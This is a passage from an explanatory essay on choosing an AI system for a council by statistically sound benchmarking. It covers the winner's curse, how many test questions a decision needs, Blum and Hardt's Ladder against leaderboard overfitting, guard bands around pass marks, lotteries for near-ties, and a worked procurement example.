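This is good evidence that a tiny difference can have a large effect on demand when a site turns it into a visible label. The effect was larger where diners had less information from other sources. If AI buyers behave the same way, a "number one" label or a certificate should matter more to buyers who can't run their own tests, such as a small council, than to a software firm that can try five models in an afternoon.

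The analogy has limits. A diner risks one disappointing meal, while an organisation buying an AI system may hold meetings, negotiate a price and run a trial before it signs. Most leaderboards also show the scores, so a careful buyer can see that first and second place are 0.2 points apart, whereas Yelp's half stars hid that information. Replacing scores with bands could create the same kind of jump at the edge of each band, even if the bands were meant to stop people reading too much into small gaps.

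An AI version of the study could combine OpenRouter's daily usage figures with a leaderboard's history and compare models that just gained first place with models that just missed it. The main difficulty would be finding enough cases, because only a few models compete for first place at any time, whereas Anderson and Magruder had hundreds of restaurants. Models also often reach first place in the week they launch, when publicity would raise demand anyway. A certificate with a fixed pass mark would give a cleaner comparison if many systems applied for it and the certifier published the scores of those that just failed.

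## Ways of testing and choosing that limit the effect

A longer test reduces the winner's curse, but a system that wins narrowly can still get the whole contract. A buyer therefore needs to know which of these problems it has before choosing a remedy.

| Problem | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | Rescore the finalists on fresh questions | More questions to write |
| Practice on the test | Hidden questions and limited feedback | Suppliers learn less about their mistakes |
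| Errors near a pass mark | A guard band | Some systems that meet the standard fail |
| All-or-nothing effect | Decide near-ties on price, split the award or draw lots | The buyer may give up a small real advantage |
| Scale stretching | Convert the gap into wrong answers or money | Someone has to estimate what an error costs |
| Compounding | Test complete tasks | Each test takes longer |
| Weak validity | A pilot on the buyer's own work | Staff time and delay |

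### Fresh questions for the finalists

The simplest way to avoid the winner's curse is to pick a shortlist on one set of questions and score the finalists on another. The luck that helped a system onto the shortlist doesn't carry over to new questions, so its second score is right on average. A bootstrap correction can estimate how much luck raised the leader's score without new questions, but it may still be off by a point or two in any one case.

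Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, uses a version of this method. During a competition, a public leaderboard shows scores on part of the test data, and the rest decides the final ranking. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied a 200-team Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs. They compared the leader on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine entries, using the 8,400 test cases that hadn't counted toward that leaderboard. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found that only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader, so the test couldn't separate the other seven from first place.

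If the council then picks the finalist with the best fresh score, a little of the winner's curse returns. With three equally good finalists, 1,000 fresh questions and errors that correlate at 0.5, the winner's score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. If the council chooses on price instead, the fresh scores stay unbiased. The council can also pool the scores from both rounds, with shrinkage, to judge which finalist is best, and quote only the fresh score when telling residents what accuracy to expect.

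### How long a test the decision needs

Suppose that two systems answer the same questions and that exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $g$ at the usual 5% significance level, the council needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{g^2}$$

questions. If the systems disagree on 16% of the questions, as A and B did, the numbers are:

| True gap to detect | Questions needed |
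|---|---|
| 10 points | 130 |
| 5 points | 500 |
| 2 points | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 12,600 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. The council's 500 questions are enough for a buyer who cares only about gaps of five points or more.

Many agent benchmarks are much shorter than that. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculated that the 48 tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified Mini give an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two systems only if the gap is at least 20.7 points. For the 307 tasks of the programming benchmark USACO, the figure is 6.6 points. Even if one system solves every task on which the two systems' results differ, a standard test needs at least six such tasks to reach significance, so a gap smaller than $6/n$ on a benchmark of $n$ tasks can never be significant. On the 33 tasks of AssistantBench, this minimum is 18.2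 points, and the best and worst systems were only 15.2 points apart.

The value of a longer test depends on what a wrong choice costs. At 40,000 questions a year and £50 for each wrong answer, one point of accuracy is worth £20,000 a year to the council. Suppose it has two finalists whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and whose errors correlate at 0.5. Choosing on 500 questions then gains about 0.35 points over choosing at random, or £7,000 a year. Choosing on 2,000 questions gains 0.48 points, which adds only about £2,500 a year. If each of the extra 1,500 questions costs £8 to write and check, the council should stop at 500 for two finalists this close, because the extra questions would cost £12,000 and return £7,600 over a three-year contract, even if the whole gap carries over to the job.

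### Choosing agents on a fixed budget

Srinivasan and Menzies studied how a software team should spend a limited budget on comparing coding agents. They took past results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and calculated what each attempt had cost. For each of seven benchmarks, they listed, in order of price, the agents that were more accurate than every cheaper agent. Each agent on a list therefore costs more and scores higher than the one before it, but in 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

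On the software-repair tasks, the leading agent cost $170.78 to run on all 48 tasks. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 points. The test couldn't separate the two, but they may still differ in quality, and a true gap of that size would matter to almost any software team. Only 4.8% of all pairs of agents on this benchmark had scores that were close and precise enough to rule out a gap of more than ten points. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore treat the cheaper agent as a candidate for further testing.

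Successive halving, the method that did best in their comparison, spends about the same amount on every candidate, drops the lower-scoring half, and repeats this with the survivors, so most of the money goes on comparing the stronger candidates. The researchers counted a choice as a success if the agent was affordable and not significantly worse than the best affordable one. On the software-repair tasks, successive halving reached an 80% success rate for $354, or 6.55% of the $5,400 that testing every agent on every task would have cost. Testing all the agents on randomly chosen tasks took $756.

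That definition of success is easy to meet on a short test. On the scientific-programming benchmark SciCode, no two agents differed significantly, so any affordable choice counted as a success. A stricter measure is how often the method found the agent with the highest score on the full set. With a quarter of the full budget, it did so 60.5% of the time on the software-repair tasks, and its choices scored 1.4 points below the best on average. The method therefore suits a buyer who wants a strong agent but doesn't insist on the very best.

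The simulations also assumed that the evaluator knows what each attempt will cost before running it. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, but it can drop a good candidate early through bad luck. Adaptive tests, which need fewer questions when the candidates vary widely, also suit the first round better than the last.

A buyer who chooses between nearly tied systems by cost needs to check the cost figures too. Some published costs were up to 11.7 times the reconstructed ones, apparently because the leaderboard had counted some tokens twice. Attempts at the hardest repair tasks cost 1.69 times as much as attempts at medium-difficulty ones, so a test that used only medium-difficulty tasks underestimated the cost of the full set by about 20%.

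### Limiting what suppliers learn from a test

Suppliers can fit their answers to a fresh test without seeing the questions if they can submit repeatedly and see their scores. Suppose a supplier sends 200 sets of random answers to a true-or-false test with 500 questions, keeps the sets that scored above half, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will score about 64%, although the supplier would still get about 50% on new questions.

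The Ladder, the method that gives Blum and Hardt's paper its title, blocks most of this by giving less feedback:

1. The organiser scores each new submission privately.
2. If the score beats the supplier's previous best by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded.
3. If it doesn't, the organiser shows the previous best again.

In one version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the old best, so it changes with each comparison. If the two submissions disagree on 80 of 500 questions, the new one must get at least nine more right than the old one, but if they disagree on only 12, four more are enough.

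New records quickly become rare when submissions are random, so the supplier learns very little. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of $\log(kn)/n$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's can grow with $\sqrt{k/n}$. They also ran the majority-vote attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a score far better than chance, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as luck would produce.

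Rerunning the photograph competition's 1,785 valid submissions through the Ladder barely changed the top ten. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound. It does put developers who make small real improvements at a disadvantage. If a new version is truly one point better and differs from the old one on 80 of 500 questions, the Ladder will publish the gain only about a third of the time.

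The protection depends on each supplier having one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses a stricter version for AI agents that do machine-learning research, in which the agent learns only whether its latest model improved on the best so far.

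The protection also weakens when a leaderboard reports several qualities. Different submissions can set records on different combinations of tasks, and each record reveals something about the test data. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test size needed for $k$ submissions grows with $\log k$ when the number of qualities is fixed, but with $\sqrt{k}$ once there are enough of them. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the test size needed doubles in the first case and grows tenfold in the second.

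They then attacked four collections of language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. Each submission sent each question to one of two models at random. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, its final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones 48.5% of the time on average. When it saw the task scores of every submission except those that an earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, the figure was 95.2%.

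These are deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. They cite an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. A council doesn't need the Ladder if each bidder submits only once, but if bidders can resubmit improved versions for months, it should give them as little feedback as it can.

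#### Blind testing by NIST

NIST keeps the test data for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) secret and runs the models itself, as a neutral third party. Organisations with suitable data can supply a task, and developers can submit models. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tasks involve controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), with 641 trials; checking human genome variants, with 10,000; and recognising public safety events in images, with 3,000.

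The programme publishes every submitted system's results with the organisation's name, which makes a bad result harder to hide than in a developer's own announcement. According to NIST's July road map (2026), the leaderboard will also show measures of uncertainty.

Blind data prevents practice on the test, but it doesn't remove luck. If ten systems each had a true accuracy of 80% and took a 10,000-question test with independent errors, the winner's score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. The programme started with results from a single model, its first phase has room for very few outside tests, and there is a queue for testing models. A council in a hurry would have to write its own hidden questions. It should use them for only one round, because the supplier of a hosted model receives every question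 the council sends to the model.

### A margin around the pass mark

Manufacturers have long had to decide from uncertain measurements whether a part meets a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), the international legal metrology organisation's edition of the guide JCGM 106, defines a guard band as the interval between the limit on the true value and the limit on the measured value. It distinguishes the risk of accepting an item that fails the standard (the consumer's risk) from the risk of rejecting one that meets it (the producer's risk). Without a guard band, a part that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of failing to meet it. If the band is two standard errors wide and the errors are normal, any accepted part has at most a 2.3% chance of failing the standard.

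Using a guard band to keep out bad parts also means rejecting some good ones. In the guide's example, a machine makes 100 resistors, of which 90 meet the specification. An inspection with a narrow guard band accepts 84, one of which is bad, and rejects 16, seven of which are good.

The council requires safe responses to 95% of its test prompts. A guard band of two standard errors raises the pass mark to about 98.1% on 200 prompts and 96.4% on 1,000. A system can then fail at most 3 of 200 prompts instead of 10, or 36 of 1,000 instead of 50.

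| True safe-response rate | Passes 200 prompts, no guard band | Passes 200 prompts, guard band | Passes 1,000 prompts, guard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 34% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 58% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 96% | 82% | 4% | 29% |
| 97% | 96% | 15% | 88% |
| 98% | over 99% | 43% | over 99% |

On 200 prompts, the guard band rejects nearly every unsafe system but also more than half of those with a true rate of 98%. A longer test allows a narrower band, which avoids most of those rejections. The council could save money by giving 200 prompts to every system and 800 more only to those with doubtful results. *Statistical methods*, an ISO standard on conformity, includes a two-stage procedure of this kind.

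The band can also go on the other side of the limit when wrongly punishing someone is the worse mistake. In the guide's example, police whose radar has a standard error of 2% need a reading of about 107 km/h in a 100 km/h zone to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. A council could set its band the same way if it wants clear evidence before suspending a system that residents already rely on.

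OIML's method assumes that someone has already corrected for known systematic errors, so it won't help if the scorer counts the wrong things as unsafe. A guard band also moves the cut-off but still leaves a strict pass or fail, so the result on one prompt can still decide whether a supplier is eligible.

### What to do with a near-tie

When two systems share a tier, the council can choose between them on price or on how well they fit its software. But if it ignored A's lead over B completely, B would win the contract with a discount of only £1.

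The council would do better to put a price on the lead. When both systems answered the same questions and their errors correlated at 0.5, A's measured lead of two points implied an expected true lead of about 0.8 points. At £20,000 a point, that is worth £16,000 a year. The council should choose B if it is cheaper by more than that, and A otherwise. If only half the lead carries over to the job, the figure falls to £8,000. Pricing the lead also keeps scale stretching from affecting the decision, because the lead is worth the same whether the council counts right answers or wrong ones.

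The council could also split the award and send half of its residents' questions to each system. Compared with giving everything to A, it should expect to lose half of the 0.8 points, or about £8,000 a year, plus the cost of a second contract. In return it gets a fallback if one supplier fails, and a direct comparison of the two systems at work. Of these options, only splitting reduces the all-or-nothing effect within a single purchase.

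#### Drawing lots

Research funders have tried another way of handling near-ties, a partial lottery in which reviewers remove weak proposals before the draw. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to allocate research money by lottery, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020). The Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019.

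The British Academy has used a lottery to award its small research grants since 2022. Reviewers check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a draw decides which of the roughly 60% that pass get money. Applications rose by about 70%, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so much of the change may come from who applied. The Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know what research the grants will produce.

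There is some evidence that funders can run lotteries and that applicants will take part, but very little that lotteries choose better projects. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches a randomised trial to test whether they do. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, several large funders, including the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, had explored the idea but not adopted it. The paper mentions concerns about public trust and researchers' wish for decisions on merit.

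AI suppliers would probably raise the same objection. A firm that has spent heavily to gain a point of accuracy won't want a draw to cancel its lead, and if buyers routinely ignored such leads, firms would have less reason to pursue them. More suppliers with adequate systems might also bid, adding to the council's testing costs. The council can address some of these concerns by publishing its rule before anyone bids.

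A lottery can also leave a sharp cut-off at the score needed to enter the draw. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) gives an example with two awards. Proposal 8 is guaranteed one, and proposals 6 and 7 each have a 50% chance of the other. If proposal 5's score rises slightly, it enters the draw, and proposals 5, 6 and 7 each have a 33% chance. In real data from two AI conferences and the Swiss funder, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's probability of selection by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs. The paper proposes a lottery in which the chance rises gradually with the score. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) instead uses an interval for each proposal's quality, so that greater uncertainty can affect who enters the draw.

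A council could apply the same idea by holding a lottery in which each system's chance of being chosen equals the probability that it is the better one, 76% for A and 24% for B. The expected loss compared with always choosing A would be about 0.2 points, or £4,000 a year, against £8,000 for a coin toss. The losing supplier would still get nothing from this contract. Suppliers of nearly equal systems would receive nearly equal shares only over many contracts, so a lottery makes more sense for a central purchaser than for one council.

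### Testing on the buyer's own work

None of these methods helps if the test measures the wrong thing. The best remedy is to test on the buyer's own tasks, but it also faces the strongest practical objections. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), written from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, lists several. New models appear faster than a bank can test them. Every candidate has to pass security and supplier checks before it can access internal data. Questions that separate the best models are hard to write, and the bank has to revise them when its products or the regulations change.

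Hudson proposes using public scores for a first screening. The method sorts 452 published benchmarks by the kind of work they resemble and gives more weight to those on which the leading models' scores still differ. The bank would still need to separately review any model it was seriously considering.

Combining public scores can distort a comparison if several benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, because a small lead on that quality then counts several times. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested this by adding copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of published scores. With equal weights, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. When the researchers gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, the average fell to 0.63. However, the new weights were no better than equal weights at predicting scores on benchmarks that the researchers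 had held back.

The council can therefore use public scores to avoid testing 50 systems, but it shouldn't rely on them to choose among the last few. It needs to test those on its own questions and then run a short pilot with real residents. The pilot is meant to catch a system that does much worse in real use than in testing, and is too small to rank close finalists.

### One purchase from ten bids to a contract

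Suppose ten suppliers bid for the council's contract. The council publishes its rules, then gives each system 50 safety prompts and rejects any that fails more than ten of them, which eliminates two.

The other eight answer the same 300 benefit questions. With errors that correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the gap between two systems is 2.3 points, so the council keeps every system within 4.6 points of the leader. Two equally good systems would differ by more than that only about 5% of the time. The council keeps four systems and drops the other four, which scored 78.7% or less.

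The four finalists then answer 1,000 fresh questions, and the three that remain after that take the full safety test:

| System | First round, 300 questions | Fresh round, 1,000 questions | Both rounds | Safety failures in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 84.0% | 81.4% | 82.0% | 18 |
| F | 82.7% | 82.0% | 82.2% | 41 |
| G | 82.0% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 22 |
| H | 81.3% | 77.6% | 78.5% | Not tested |

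E's score falls by 2.6 points on fresh questions, and it loses first place. The council drops H because it scores 4.4 points below F in the fresh round, a gap of more than three standard errors. The other three are too close to rank.

On the safety test, E and G are well inside the limit of 36 failures. F's 41 failures put it above the 95% standard but inside the guard band, so the council tests it on another 1,000 prompts. F fails on 44 of these, bringing its total to 85 out of 2,000, which exceeds the limit of 80 for a test of that length. The council rejects F, even though there is about a 93% chance that it meets the standard, if all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand. The council had decided in advance that it would rather reject a safe system than admit an unsafe one.

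Over both rounds, E is 0.85 points ahead of G. If true scores again have a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected true gap is about 0.5 points and E has a 73% chance of being better. That lead is worth about £10,500 a year at most. E costs £15,000 a year more than G (£90,000 compared with £75,000), so G is the better buy.

Before signing a contract, the council runs both systems for a month, sends each resident's question to one of them at random, and has staff check every answer before it goes out. Specialists then mark 400 answers from each system. E gets 317 right (79.3%) and G gets 314 (78.5%), each with a margin of error of about four points. Neither system's performance drops sharply in use, and the pilot gives no reason to prefer E. The council gives G a one-year contract with an option to extend.

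After that, specialists mark 100 randomly chosen answers a month. One month's sample has a margin of error of about eight points, so it will reveal only a serious decline. A full year's sample narrows the margin to about 2.3 points before the decision on whether to extend.

On the general index that Demirer and colleagues used, a two-point lead equaled about seven weeks of ordinary progress in 2025, so it could disappear before a three-month purchasing process ends. This is another reason to keep the contract short and spend little effort ranking the finalists.

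The process also costs the council about £18,500 before it signs, at £8 for each benefit question, £2 for each safety prompt and £5 for each answer that specialists mark in the pilot. Choosing G over E is worth about £4,500 a year, or £13,500 over three years, so separating the close finalists would not pay for the process. Removing weak systems does, because a system that is truly five points worse than the leader would cost the council an extra £100,000 a year, and the 300 questions in the first accuracy round cost only £2,400. A poorer council could run just that round and the safety test, then choose among the remaining systems on price. It would then risk buying H, which would cost it about £60,000 more a year if H is really three points worse than the others.
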